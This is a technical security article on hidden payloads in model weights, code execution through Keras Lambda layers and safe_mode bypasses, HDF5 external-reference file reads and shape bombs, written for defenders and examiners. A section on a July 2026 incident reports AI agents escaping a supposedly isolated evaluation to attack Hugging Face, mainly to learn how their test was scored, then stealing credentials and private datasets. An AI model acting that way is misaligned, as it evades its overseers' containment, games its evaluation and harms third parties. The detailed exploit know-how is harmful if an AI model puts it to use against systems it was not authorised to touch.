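GrayShield changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, on test sets of 512 examples each. The result barely changed when the attacker repeated the payload three or five times, rearranged it or added an error-correcting code. No decoder can recover the payload once the defender has replaced every bit that held it with unrelated bits.

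This reasoning also applies to the fixed pattern, and Foundjem and colleagues say that removal needs neither the Gray code nor a secret key. Their version's advantage is that it disturbs the distribution of the weights less. Someone who only wants to remove low-bit data from a Keras model should be able to use a much simpler overwrite and then check that the model still performs well.

GrayShield's guarantee covers only the bits that the defender overwrites. By default, it does not overwrite the embedding layers, which turn words or image patches into numbers, or the final classifier. A payload in either would survive, as would one in higher-order bits or in the file's metadata. The researchers tested only 32-bit weights. *MEASER* describes a payload that doesn't depend on the lowest bits, and replacing enough bits to remove it sharply reduced the model's performance.

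### Reordering the weights

Another defence changes the order of the weights but keeps their values. For example, the hidden layer of the small network that huntr described has 64 units, each with its own column in the 10 × 64 kernel, its own bias and its own row in the next layer's 64 × 1 kernel. If someone swaps two units and moves all three parts together, the network performs the same calculation, but a program that reads the hidden bits from their original positions gets them in the wrong order.

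In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) extended this to all the weights of a language model. They tested it on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and hid payloads in one array at a time using MaleficNet, low-bit replacement and sign mapping. Their reordering made the payload unreadable in every trial.

An earlier method, NeuPerm, never stopped a payload in the embeddings, because it doesn't move them. It always stopped payloads in the ordinary dense layers. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, it stopped 77 per cent of the MaleficNet payloads. NeuPerm moves the attention weights in blocks, and TinyLlama has only four blocks per layer. Of the 24 possible orders, seven leave at least two blocks in place, which can be enough for MaleficNet's error correction to recover the payload. Wood and Stringer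 avoid this by choosing only orders in which every block moves.

Their perfect score covers only three hiding methods, all of which rely on fixed positions. An attacker who expected reordering could sort the units by the high-order bits of their weights before hiding the data, and the extraction program could sort them the same way before reading it, which should undo the shuffle. Wood and Stringer didn't test this combination, although their attack uses a similar sorting rule.

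The attack, PermaNet, stores data in the order of the units. There are 64! ways to arrange 64 units (64 × 63 × 62 and so on down to 1), so the choice of one arrangement can encode log₂(64!) bits, or almost 296, which is enough for 36 bytes. Large models can hold far more. Wood and Stringer hid a 704 KB animated image in Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and recovered it perfectly. Reordering moves the weights without changing their values, so a detector that looks for unnatural values won't find any. In theory the model's behaviour doesn't change either, but rounding errors changed its most likely next word about 1.3 per cent of the time. Reordering the units again at random removed the image.

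Attackers are also designing hidden data to survive changes to the model. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes a dishonest insider who converts medical images into compact codes and places them among a model's parameters before training. The insider aims to recover the images even after fine-tuning, pruning (removing less important weights) or rounding. Li and colleagues' attack instead hid the scans in a model that had already been trained.

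None of these removal studies used Keras models in HDF5 files. Overwriting low-order bits should transfer easily, because the number format is the same. Reordering units is harder, because the software has to know how each layer's units connect to the next layer, and a mistake would break the model.

### Why hidden bytes need a trigger

Malware stored in the weights or after the recorded end of the file stays inactive unless something loads its bytes as instructions and starts them. Keras treats weights as numbers to multiply, and neither Keras nor the HDF5 library does anything with a program stored after the recorded end of the file.

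An attacker needs a second piece of code to find the hidden bytes, put them back together and run them. StegoNet's designers proposed triggers that respond to the model's output, according to the survey *Stegomalware* (2021), but a program must still watch the output and act on it. Wood and Stringer assume that a short loading routine runs when the victim opens the model. This routine can consist entirely of ordinary array operations and contain none of the malware, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code may miss it.

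In a legacy .h5 model, the routine that triggers a hidden payload could be in a Lambda layer. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) shows how to add such a layer to an existing model. The routine could also be in a script that comes with the model or in a separate Python package, so an examiner who finds a payload but no trigger in the .h5 file needs to look at everything that arrived with it.

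Stolen data hidden in a model needs no trigger on the victim's computer. An insider like the one in Li and colleagues' study can extract the scans later on another machine. Running such a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software, would reveal nothing unusual, because the model only makes predictions.

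## How can a saved model run an attacker's code when it is loaded?

A Lambda layer is the usual way to put executable code in a Keras model file. The recipient's copy of Keras already has the code for ordinary layers but lacks the function a developer wrote for a Lambda layer, so Keras saves that function in the file.

The layer has legitimate uses. Its Keras 2 source file, *lambda_layer.py*, gives the example of squaring the input with `lambda x: x ** 2` (`lambda` is Python's keyword for a short function without a name). But Keras does not restrict what the function does, so the function could also delete files or open a network connection, with the same permissions as the program that loaded the model.

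### How Keras stores the function

The squaring function gets into the file in four steps:

1. Python compiles the function to bytecode, the compact instructions that its interpreter executes. Here they amount to "fetch x, fetch 2, raise to the power, return".
2. When the developer saves the model, Keras passes the compiled function to marshal, a module in Python's standard library. marshal turns it into a string of bytes that also includes the function's constants, the names it uses and the path of its source file.
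3. Keras encodes these bytes as base64, which represents any data in ordinary text characters, because JSON can't hold raw bytes.
4. Keras puts the text into the layer's entry, next to any default arguments and captured values, and writes the entry into model_config.

In a legacy .h5 file, the result looks roughly like this, with the base64 text cut short:

```
{
  "class_name": "Lambda",
  "config": {
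    "name": "square",
    "function": {
      "class_name": "__tuple__",
      "items": ["4wEAAAA...", null, null]
    },
    "function_type": "lambda",
    "module": "__main__",
    "output_shape": null,
    "arguments": {}
  }
}
```

Keras 2 stores any function written in Python under the label "lambda", even a named one, because Python uses the same type for named and unnamed functions. It can also store functions in two other settings of the layer, output_shape and mask, so an examiner should read all three settings.

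The strings that HiddenLayer and huntr printed from their examples both begin with 4wE, which is base64 for the byte E3 followed by a 1. E3 normally marks a code object in marshal's format, and the 1 is the number of arguments. The source path can also be useful evidence, although an attacker can put a false one there. For example, huntr's string contains the path of a temporary file from a Jupyter notebook on a Mac.

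### When the code runs

Loading reverses these steps. Corgea, a software security company, quotes func_load, the Keras 3 function that does this. The function decodes the base64, passes the bytes to marshal.loads and wraps the resulting code object in a new Python function. At this point the attacker's function is in memory, but nothing has called it.

Keras calls the stored function moments later, when it connects the layers by passing a stand-in for the input through each one. A Lambda layer processes this stand-in by calling its stored function. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) traces this route through the Keras 3 code. The function runs before load_model returns, so the victim doesn't have to make a prediction. If a file gives no input shape, Keras may have nothing to pass through the layers yet, and the function would presumably run when the model is first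 used.

huntr's article puts the danger one step earlier and states that marshal.loads can execute code while it decodes. The source code doesn't support this, since marshal.loads builds the code object and only the later call runs it. Decoding isn't entirely harmless either. HiddenLayer points out that Python's manual warns against using marshal on untrusted data, and malformed data could crash the interpreter. But the Lambda attack doesn't rely on any flaw in marshal.

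An examiner can decode an embedded function and read it without running it. HiddenLayer did this with exploit.h5, a Keras model that someone in Russia uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal on 25 December 2022. The disassembled function prints the word "INFECTED" and returns its input unchanged. HiddenLayer concluded that a researcher had probably uploaded the file to test antivirus products.

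However, the base64 text that HiddenLayer printed from the same file is a different function. It decodes to one line that pads an image, from a copy of TensorFlow's object-detection code, and its source path includes a Windows user name. The file therefore seems to contain at least one harmless Lambda layer as well as the test payload. A Lambda layer is not proof that a model is malicious, but the rest of the file still needs checking even if one layer turns out to be harmless.

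### marshal or pickle?

Keras encodes the function with marshal. HiddenLayer found marshal.dumps in the code that saves the layer, and func_load uses marshal.loads to read it back. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-9905 Detail* and Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting keras package, versions [,3.11.0)* (2025), which covers a related flaw, both wrongly refer to "pickled code".

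Pickle is Python's general-purpose module for saving objects, and many PyTorch models use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and one of those instructions calls a function with arguments from the file. An attacker's code can therefore run while Python is reading the file. The marshal format has no such instruction, so the attacker depends on Keras to run the code after Python has read it.

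A scanner that looks only for dangerous pickle instructions will find none in a Lambda layer, which stores its function as Python bytecode. Bytecode changes between Python versions, which is why the Keras 3 manual page *Lambda layer* calls this way of saving "fundamentally non-portable and potentially unsafe". An attacker therefore has to build the payload for the victim's Python version. If a suspect model does nothing in a sandbox, the sandbox may have the wrong version.

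### The arrival of safe_mode

HiddenLayer demonstrated the attack in May 2023. A short script loaded an existing .h5 model, added a Lambda layer and saved the model again. The next time someone loaded the model, Python printed "This model has been hijacked!" The script could have inserted any other command.

The Keras developers had started work on a defence in December 2022. It became load_model's safe_mode option in Keras 2.13 and is on by default. When it is on, Keras stops with an error if it reaches embedded bytecode, before decoding the function.

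In April 2024, the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting group at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning about the older versions. *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (VU#253266) covers the flaw CVE-2024-3660 and recommends upgrading to Keras 2.13 or later and using the newer .keras format. It also explains that Keras doesn't perform the check on SavedModel or legacy .h5 files. Someone who upgraded but kept loading .h5 files was therefore still exposed to the attack that HiddenLayer had shown a year earlier.

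In Keras 2, load_model (defined in *saving_api.py*) passes the safe_mode setting to the loader only if the file's name ends in .keras and the file is a ZIP archive. It sends every other file to the legacy loader without the setting. The Lambda layer's code then checks whether safe mode is on and, because nothing has turned it on, decodes the function. The same happens with an HDF5 file renamed model.keras, because it isn't a ZIP archive.

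### CVE-2025-9905 and the older Keras code

Keras 3 had the same gap (CVE-2025-9905). When loading .h5 files, load_model ignored the safe_mode setting without a warning. OSV lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected.

The documentation stated that safe_mode applied only to the newer format, and the person who reported the flaw acknowledged that the behaviour was partly intentional. He objected that Keras accepted the setting but did not apply it. He proposed that load_model should stop with an error if someone used safe_mode=True with an .h5 file.

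Keras 3.11.3 fixed the flaw by extending the safe_mode setting to .h5 files. Loading an .h5 model with embedded bytecode should now produce an error, while ordinary .h5 models still load. A user can turn this protection off with safe_mode=False.

This fix is for the Keras 3 package. OSV's record doesn't mention tf-keras, the package that continues Keras 2. According to the Keras documentation, safe_mode in tf-keras still applies only to the newer format, and the tf-keras edition of *Lambda layer* still describes saving functions as bytecode. The Keras 2 code in older TensorFlow installations accepts malicious .h5 files even with safe_mode=True, and it is safest to assume that tf-keras accepts them too.

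### How .keras files got past safe_mode

The problem continued after the move to the .keras format. The table lists the numbered flaws, including the two already described, and the versions each affects.

| Flaw | Made public | What could run or load | Affected Keras versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | April 2024 | Bytecode in a Lambda layer | Before 2.13; all of Keras 2 for .h5 |
| CVE-2025-1550 | March 2025 | Functions from any installed Python module | 3.0 to 3.8 |
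| GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3 | August 2025 | Keras's own download function | 3.0 to 3.10 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | September 2025 | Bytecode, after the file turns safe mode off | Before 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | September 2025 | Bytecode in an .h5 file | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | April 2026 | A SavedModel stored elsewhere | 3.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | July 2026 | Bytecode, when safe mode has no setting | 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, probably earlier ones too |
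| CVE-2026-12484 | July 2026 | Pickle data, when safe mode has no setting | 3.15.0 |

**CVE-2025-1550** let an attacker run code without embedding any in the model file. Each entry in a .keras archive's config.json gives a module and a class name, such as keras.layers and Dense. Keras imported whatever module was listed and took the class or function from it. Safe mode refused only entries marked as embedded bytecode, so a Lambda layer could instead name a function already on the victim's computer, and Keras would call it while rebuilding the model.

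Keras always passes the layer's input as the first argument to the function it calls, and the file controls only the named arguments after it. The attacker therefore needed a function that accepts this input and can still do damage. Security researchers call such a function a gadget. JFrog found one in Python's standard library, heapq.nsmallest, which finds the smallest items in a list. It lets the caller supply another function to apply to each item, and that function could run system commands.

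Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, restricted these references to the keras, keras_hub, keras_cv and keras_nlp packages. Legacy .h5 files were already more limited because the Keras 2 Lambda code looks up a function's name only among objects that the program has registered or supplied.

**The bypass of that fix** used a function in Keras itself, keras.utils.get_file, which downloads a file from a web address to a folder. A model file could set both the address and the folder. JFrog described how an attacker could use this to replace the list of keys that a computer accepts for remote login over SSH, and then log in. Neither safe mode nor the new restriction stopped this attack, because the model contains no code of its own and the function comes from an approved package.

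huntr warned that the fixed first argument might limit this attack in practice. But OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) includes a test in which loading such a model created a new file in the computer's temporary folder, so the limit was not enough to prevent it. JFrog had publicly named the function in March 2025, and OSV published its advisory in August.

The advisory suggests blocking all Lambda layers on request, letting users list the functions that a Lambda layer may call, and removing dangerous functions from the approved packages. The third is the hardest to complete because somebody has to check every function in four large packages, and then each new function that developers add.

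**CVE-2025-9906** was simpler still. Keras has a function that turns off safe mode for the whole program, and Snyk explains that a config.json file could call it. Because Keras processes the file's entries in order, an early entry could turn off safe mode before Keras reached a Lambda layer containing ordinary bytecode.

HiddenLayer found another flaw the same summer. Its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) gives an example that loads a model directly from Hugging Face with safe_mode=True, using JAX rather than TensorFlow to run it. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and the Keras developers published a fix on 13 August. The developers then didn't answer HiddenLayer's proposal for a joint announcement, and HiddenLayer disclosed the flaw publicly on 17 October. For about two months, anyone who studied the fix could have worked out the flaw before most users had heard of it.

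### SavedModel graphs

SavedModel, TensorFlow's directory format, avoids embedded Python. It stores a graph, or network, of TensorFlow operators such as addition and matrix multiplication. HiddenLayer found that TensorFlow's operator for calling Python code did not survive in a saved graph.

Some permitted operators can still do damage. ReadFile reads a file from the disk, WriteFile writes one, and MatchingFiles lists the contents of folders. HiddenLayer built a test model that returned the contents of a text file as its prediction, and another that wrote a new file while otherwise doing simple arithmetic. Many services return only a predicted category, so HiddenLayer also built an image classifier that leaked a file one byte at a time when it received certain images.

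Writing a file can be enough to take over a computer. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* gives the example of overwriting the SSH login keys, which the get_file attack also targets. It classes the operators as dangerous when someone loads the model, but in both companies' examples the file operators are in the function that runs when someone uses the model for a prediction.

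These operators also have ordinary uses. JFrog notes that many models use ReadFile to fetch input data from a path that the user supplies, so an examiner has to check which path the operator receives. JFrog's script for this check first loads the suspect model into TensorFlow, which seems unwise because JFrog lists loading as the dangerous step.

A Keras file can load these operators from an external SavedModel. TFSMLayer is a Keras 3 layer that wraps a SavedModel for use in a Keras model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), a .keras file could include this layer with a path of the attacker's choice, and Keras would load the SavedModel from that path even with safe mode on. The attacker's operators would then run at the first prediction. Safe mode began to refuse the layer in the January 2026 release described in NewReleases' *Keras 3.13.2*.

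An examiner who reads only the .keras file would find a layer name and a path, but no bytecode or file operators. The harmful part would be in a separate directory, which may no longer exist by the time of the investigation.

### When nobody has set safe mode

The two flaws from July 2026 affect programs that rebuild layers without calling load_model. Inside Keras, safe mode can be on, off, or not set. load_model sets it, but if a program passes a layer's description straight to lower-level functions, safe mode may be unset.

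OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) explains that the Lambda code treated "not set" as "off" because of one Python expression, `safe_mode or in_safe_mode()`. When neither value is set, the expression returns an empty value, which Python treats as false. The guard raised an error only for a true value, so Keras decoded the bytecode. Corgea found that version 3.15.0 reversed the default, and Keras now refuses the function unless someone has explicitly turned safe mode off.

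OSV lists only version 3.14.0 as affected, but Corgea found the same line in 3.14.1, and huntr's article on the Lambda exploit quotes it from 3.10.0. The flaw therefore probably predates 3.14.0 by at least several versions. The .h5 loader never received a setting, so the same treatment of "not set" would also explain why it ran embedded code for so long.

Version 3.15.0 had a similar problem in a different layer. TorchModuleWrapper lets a Keras model include a PyTorch component, which it stores as pickle data. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* reports that the function that rebuilds this layer reads the pickle data with PyTorch's protection switched off, unless the program has turned on Keras's safe mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) dates the flaw to 19 July, 16 days after OSV published the Lambda flaw.

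Conversion tools and model registries are the most likely to be affected, because they often rebuild or copy layers automatically. An examiner could also be exposed by copying a suspicious entry out of a file and passing it to `keras.layers.deserialize` to inspect it without loading the whole model. On an affected version, this call decodes the attacker's function without safe mode, and the function runs as soon as anything calls the layer.

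### Is an unsafe model a security flaw?

TensorFlow's security policy states that models are programs and that using an untrusted one "is equivalent to running untrusted code". It adds that TensorFlow is not a sandbox and that a model may read files, use the network and start other programs. When HiddenLayer reported its findings in 2023, Google replied that the issue was "not severe enough for us to track it as a security bug" and recommended a sandbox. A year later, Google told the CERT Coordination Center that the Lambda problem was not a vulnerability because the documentation covered it sufficiently.

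The CERT Coordination Center published its warning anyway. It argued that many newer developers download models from public sites without knowing this policy, and reasonably expect a model only to compute predictions. A numbered vulnerability also gives users a concrete reason to upgrade, which a policy document does not.

The person who reported CVE-2025-9905 informally asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect from loading an .h5 file with safe_mode=True. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small, but security researchers are more likely than most users to know how such a setting behaves.

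The maintainers are right about the underlying risk, because a format that can name functions and choose their arguments will be hard to make safe by blocking the dangerous ones. Developers fixed one route after another between 2023 and 2026, and researchers kept finding new ones, often in functions written for legitimate purposes. JFrog, which found two of these routes, also concluded that patching individual flaws is not enough and that untrusted models need a sandbox.

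But the policy doesn't excuse a setting called safe_mode that fails silently. Keras turns it on by default and describes it as protection against arbitrary code, so people will rely on it. The Keras developers seem to have accepted this, because they fixed the .h5 gap even though the documentation had disclosed it.

Even if safe_mode worked perfectly, people would still have to turn it off to load some legitimate models. Keras' *serialization_lib*, a Keras 2 source file, warns developers that reloading a model saved with an unnamed function will require safe_mode=False. The error message that the recipient sees suggests the same setting if they trust the source. An attacker can put that instruction on a model's download page, where it would look no different from the instructions for a legitimate model.

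## How can a model file read other files or exhaust memory without containing code?

Even if safe_mode blocked all embedded code, a model file could still make Keras read a private file from the victim's disk or request more memory than the computer has. Both can happen in step 3 of loading, when Keras copies in the weights, because safe_mode has no effect there. The attacker doesn't need a bug in the HDF5 library, because the library is working as designed.

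### Three ways to draw data from another file

Scientists often spread one experiment over many files, and HDF5 has three features that let one file draw on others.

External storage keeps a dataset's name, shape and number type in the HDF5 file but its values in one or more other files. The dataset's header lists those files, with a starting position and a length in bytes for each. A laboratory can use this to present an instrument's raw output as an HDF5 dataset without copying it. The HDF5 library doesn't check what kind of file it is reading, so the list could also contain the path of a password file.

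An external link is an entry in a group that leads to an object in another HDF5 file. It consists of the file's name and the object's path inside that file. When a program accesses the entry, the library opens the second file and returns the object.

A virtual dataset is an array assembled from pieces of other datasets, which can be in other HDF5 files. An observatory that records one file per hour could use a virtual dataset to present a whole day's data as a single array.

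External storage is the most dangerous of these because it can read any file that the program has permission to read. External links and virtual datasets can only read valid HDF5 files, but on a research computer those still include a lot of valuable material, such as unpublished models and experimental data.

A program that reads any of these through h5py normally gets an ordinary array, with no sign that the numbers came from another file. A hash of the model file covers the reference but not the data it points to, so the same file can produce different weights on two computers. An examiner who loads the model may read a file from their own disk instead of the victim's. If a virtual dataset's source file is missing, the library fills the gap with a default value, usually zero, without reporting an error.

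### How a private file ends up in the weights

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026) describes the attack on Keras (CVE-2026-1669). The attacker takes a normal weights file and replaces one of its arrays with a dataset of the same name. The new dataset uses external storage to refer to a file that the attacker expects to find on the victim's computer. When the victim loads the weights, the library reads that file and Keras copies its bytes into the model.

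The test in the advisory used a dense layer with 32 units. Its bias has 32 numbers of four bytes each, so it can hold 128 bytes of the private file. If the layer's input is all zeros, its output is the bias, and anyone who sees that output can turn the numbers back into bytes. For example, the four letters "root" become a single weight of about 7.6 × 10³¹.

The private bytes can also leave the computer in a re-saved model. The copy stores them as an ordinary array and no longer refers to any other file, which removes the evidence of where they came from. In *Decoding HDF5*, loading and re-saving a model removed the injected data, but here it makes the leak permanent.

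The attacker still needs to see the outputs or the new file. Someone who loads the model on a laptop and keeps the results private leaks nothing to the attacker. People are at risk if they run a service that returns predictions to strangers, or if they adapt a downloaded model and publish the result. The attacker must also guess the path of a file that the program can read, although many system files are in the same place on every Linux computer. Weights of 10³¹ would probably ruin the model's predictions, which a person might notice, but an automated pipeline could re-save and upload the model before anyone checked it.

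The advisory also reports success with an external link to /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts on a Linux system. This is doubtful because an external link needs an HDF5 target, and /etc/passwd is plain text. The advisory's trace shows the program opening and reading the file, but the library has to read the start of any file to find out whether it is HDF5. The external-storage result doesn't have this problem.

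### Three rounds of fixes in Keras

The author first demonstrated the attack on 18 October 2025 against TensorFlow 2.12.0 and repeated it the next day with Keras 3.11.3. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), published on 18 February, rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10. Keras 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 fixed it.

These version numbers belong to the Keras 3 package. TensorFlow 2.12.0 came with Keras 2. According to OSV, the older HDF5 loading code is also vulnerable, but OSV lists no fixed version of it. An examiner should assume that an old TensorFlow installation follows external references.

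The first fix did not cover virtual datasets. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), Keras's dataset verification function did not check the `is_virtual` property. An attacker could therefore use a virtual dataset instead of external storage to read any HDF5 file whose path they could guess. The text of the record, published on 1 July 2026, describes versions up to 3.13.2 as affected, but its version list also includes 3.14.0. The list is more plausible, because the fixes arrived in 3.12.2 and 3.14.1.

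External links caused the third problem. By this time Keras had two helper functions that fetch groups and datasets safely and refuse external links. They also refuse soft links, which are shortcuts to another path and can lead to an external link. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-9335*, an entry in a security company's database, reports that the helpers were not used by `keras.saving.load_weights` or by KerasFileEditor, a tool for inspecting and changing weights files.

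A cautious person might choose either `load_weights`, which doesn't rebuild any layers from the file, or KerasFileEditor, which doesn't load the model at all. On an affected version, either one would follow a link from the suspect file to another file and copy in whatever it found there.

Enginsight lists versions up to 3.14.0 as affected and names no fixed version. Keras 3.14.1 probably contains the fix, since it falls outside that range and checks HDF5 content more strictly, but it is worth testing with a harmless linked file before anyone depends on it.

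The table also includes two memory-exhaustion flaws, which work differently.

| Flaw | Made public | Feature | Affected Keras 3 versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1669 | February 2026 | External storage | 3.0.0 to 3.12.0, 3.13.0 and 3.13.1 | 3.12.1, 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12480 | July 2026 | Virtual datasets | Up to 3.13.2, and probably 3.14.0 | 3.12.2, 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-9335 | 2026 | External links | Up to 3.14.0 | No version listed |
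| CVE-2026-0897 | January 2026 | Huge declared shape, in KerasFileEditor | 3.0.0 to 3.12.0, 3.13.0 and probably 3.13.1 | 3.12.1, 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12570 | August 2026 | Huge declared shape, in load_model | Up to 3.14.0, and possibly 3.15.0 | 3.12.3, and possibly 3.15.0 |

safe_mode did not stop any of the three file-reading attacks, and this time the reason is not a missing setting or a bad default. A dataset with external storage contains no code and creates no object, so there is nothing for safe_mode to refuse.

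The Keras developers were trying to secure three features one at a time, in several parts of the program. Each fix covered only the feature and function that somebody had reported, so an attacker needed just one combination of feature and function that nobody had checked.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents used external storage to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them.

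Hugging Face shows a preview of the datasets that people upload. A program called a worker opens each file, reads the first rows and sends them to whoever requested the preview. This gave the agents a way to get data back, which an attack on a private user lacks.

According to OpenAI's technical report, at 03:12 UTC on 11 July an agent built an HDF5 file whose dataset used external storage to refer to /proc/self/environ. On Linux, a program that reads this path gets its own environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The path is the same on every Linux machine, so the agent didn't need to know anything about the worker's disk. The agent uploaded the file at 04:35 and requested the preview three minutes later. The worker opened the file, followed the reference and returned its environment variables as rows of data.

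METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports this account. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research read the agents' own records at OpenAI's offices. They place the first successful file read at around 04:40 and quote the agent's note: "HDF5 external arbitrary file read confirmed." Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds more turned to attacking Hugging Face.

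The exposed settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which the agents had posted to a shared message board by 05:04. The worker also returned source files, according to Heber and Pourmal. METR found that many of the agents then used the file-reading trick to download private datasets, and OpenAI describes one agent using a stolen credential to obtain keys for cloud storage.

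The HDF5 file gave the agents secrets through external storage, but it did not run any commands. They first ran commands at 16:07, more than eleven hours later, through a separate flaw in how Hugging Face processed templates in dataset settings. That flaw gave them control of workers and a way into the company's wider systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to two ways of running code through a malicious dataset and did not mention HDF5. The company's later technical timeline, which Heber and Pourmal cite, describes reading files through HDF5 as a separate method that executed no code. The disclosure came only days after the attack, and the later accounts are a better guide to the HDF5 method.

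Gerd Heber, the HDF Group's executive director, explains in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) that Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its dataset service handles external references, and that nobody had to update the HDF5 library. Hugging Face also closed the two code-execution routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

### Was this a vulnerability in HDF5?

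A talk at the Black Hat security conference called external storage an HDF5 vulnerability. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* disputes this, noting that external storage is a documented feature that dates from the first release of HDF5 in November 1998. The uploaded files were valid, and the library read them correctly. The library can open only what the program using it can open. In the HDF Group's view, the weakness was that a service with access to secrets acted on a file from a stranger. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

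The argument is sound, though limited. Installing a newer HDF5 library would not have protected Hugging Face, and calling the feature a library bug could lead other services to wait for an update that would not help them.

However, OpenAI's report casts doubt on the HDF Group's statement that the incident involved no memory-safety error in HDF5. The report describes a second HDF5 technique from the same day, in which an agent made a worker read past the end of a block of memory and return some of the adjacent data. Such a read is a memory-safety error, but the report does not establish whether the faulty code was in the HDF5 library or in software around it. The HDF Group's statement holds for external storage but may not hold for the whole incident.

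When a user raised the issue of external storage, the h5py developers said that a program could check every dataset for it, but that doing so was laborious. They recommended a sandbox for files that are truly untrusted. They had no simple way to switch the feature off, so they asked the HDF Group for one in a public request, issue #6618, which also covers external links and virtual datasets.

The history of Keras is a good argument for such a switch. Its developers knew about the danger and wrote their own checks, but missed virtual datasets and two functions. A single setting in the library, applied whenever it is about to open another file, would have covered all of these cases. However, some scientific files depend on external data, and refusing it by default would break them. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the HDF Group asks developers which of these features their work needs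 and what an "untrusted-file profile" should forbid. Heber and Pourmal's audit, whose evidence runs to 27 August 2026, treats the new controls as proposals.

### The shape bomb

A shape bomb attacks the computer's memory by declaring an array far larger than the file that contains it. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-0897* (2026) uses the example of an array with 50 million rows and 50 million columns:

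```
50,000,000 x 50,000,000   = 2.5 x 10^15 numbers
2.5 x 10^15 x 4 bytes     = 10^16 bytes
10^16 / 2^50              = about 8.88 pebibytes
```

A pebibyte is 2⁵⁰ bytes, or a little over a million gigabytes. Holding the array would take the memory of 625,000 laptops with 16 GB each, although the file that declares it is only 100 to 400 KB.

The file is small mainly because a chunked dataset needs to store only its written chunks. When a program reads a missing chunk, the library supplies a default value. Scientists use this for arrays that are mostly empty, so a large shape in a small file is not an error in itself. The advisory attributes the small size to gzip compression, but gzip alone would leave a file of some 10 terabytes, because it shrinks even the most repetitive data by a factor of only about 1,000.

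The harm comes from one line of Keras code that reads each dataset in full. h5py then requests enough memory for the declared shape before anything checks that shape against the size of the file or of the layer.

The example's request for 8.88 pebibytes may do less damage than a smaller one. An ordinary 64-bit PC can't give a program that much memory even in theory, so the request should fail immediately with an error that the program can catch. An array of 200,000 by 200,000 numbers needs 160 GB. Linux may grant that request at first, because it often allows programs to reserve more memory than is available, and then kill the program when memory runs out. On a shared server, other programs could slow down or crash too.

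NVD's *CVE-2026-0897 Detail* (2026) dates the flaw to 15 January and lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.0 as affected. GitLab also includes 3.13.1, and it is safer to assume that version is affected because GitLab lists the flaw as fixed in 3.13.2.

The first fix covered only KerasFileEditor, an inspection tool, although both records imply that the flaw affected normal model loading, and GitLab calls KerasFileEditor the "model loader". OSV's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026), published on 10 August, reports that `load_model` read oversized arrays in the same way and still did so after that fix. Someone who upgraded in January and relied on the two records would have wrongly thought that loading a model was safe from shape bombs.

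According to the second record, the victim's program ended with exit code 137. On Linux this normally means that the system killed the program, as it does when memory runs out. The record lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed versions but also describes 3.15.0 as affected, so 3.15.0 needs testing before anyone relies on it to stop a shape bomb.

Checking the weights may also be too late, because Keras has already built the layers by then. A JSON description of a dense layer with 50 million inputs and 50 million units should therefore cause the same memory request in step 2, even if the HDF5 arrays are tiny. None of these CVE records covers this case, but it follows from the order in which Keras loads a model.

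### How serious are these flaws?

Heber and Pourmal rated 14 specific ways an HDF5 file could harm an application. They rated only the Hugging Face scenario critical, and they advise anyone running a similar service to contain the problem before it processes another file, and within 24 hours at the latest. They rated the external-storage flaw in Keras high and the shape bomb moderate. They worked mainly from public documents and did not reproduce the attacks.

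This order seems right. The Hugging Face service opened strangers' files automatically, could access valuable secrets and sent the results back. The Keras attack works only if a victim loads the file and then shares something. A shape bomb interrupts work but does not reveal anything, and restarting the program usually ends the disruption.

The audit also includes a flaw in TensorFlow 2.17.0, CVE-2026-2492, which it rates high. The HDF5 library can load plugins, small programs that add features such as new compression methods. TensorFlow let the library look for plugins in an unsecured folder. Someone with an ordinary account on the same computer could put a malicious plugin there and have it run with another user's permissions. The harmful code is in the plugin, not the model file, so an examiner who studies only the model would miss it. TensorFlow's developers responded by disabling HDF5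 plugins.

Heber and Pourmal trace all of these problems to one mistake, which they call "trust-boundary confusion". Developers treat an HDF5 file as passive data, although it can influence which files a program opens, how much memory it requests and which plugins it loads.

### Checks to make before reading any array

Every one of these features leaves a trace in the file's headers, so an examiner can find it without reading the data. With h5py, the checks are short:

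| What to look for | Check in h5py | Result for an ordinary Keras file |
|---|---|---|
| External link | `group.get(name, getlink=True)` | A hard link |
| External storage | `dataset.external` | `None` |
| Virtual dataset | `dataset.is_virtual` | `False` |
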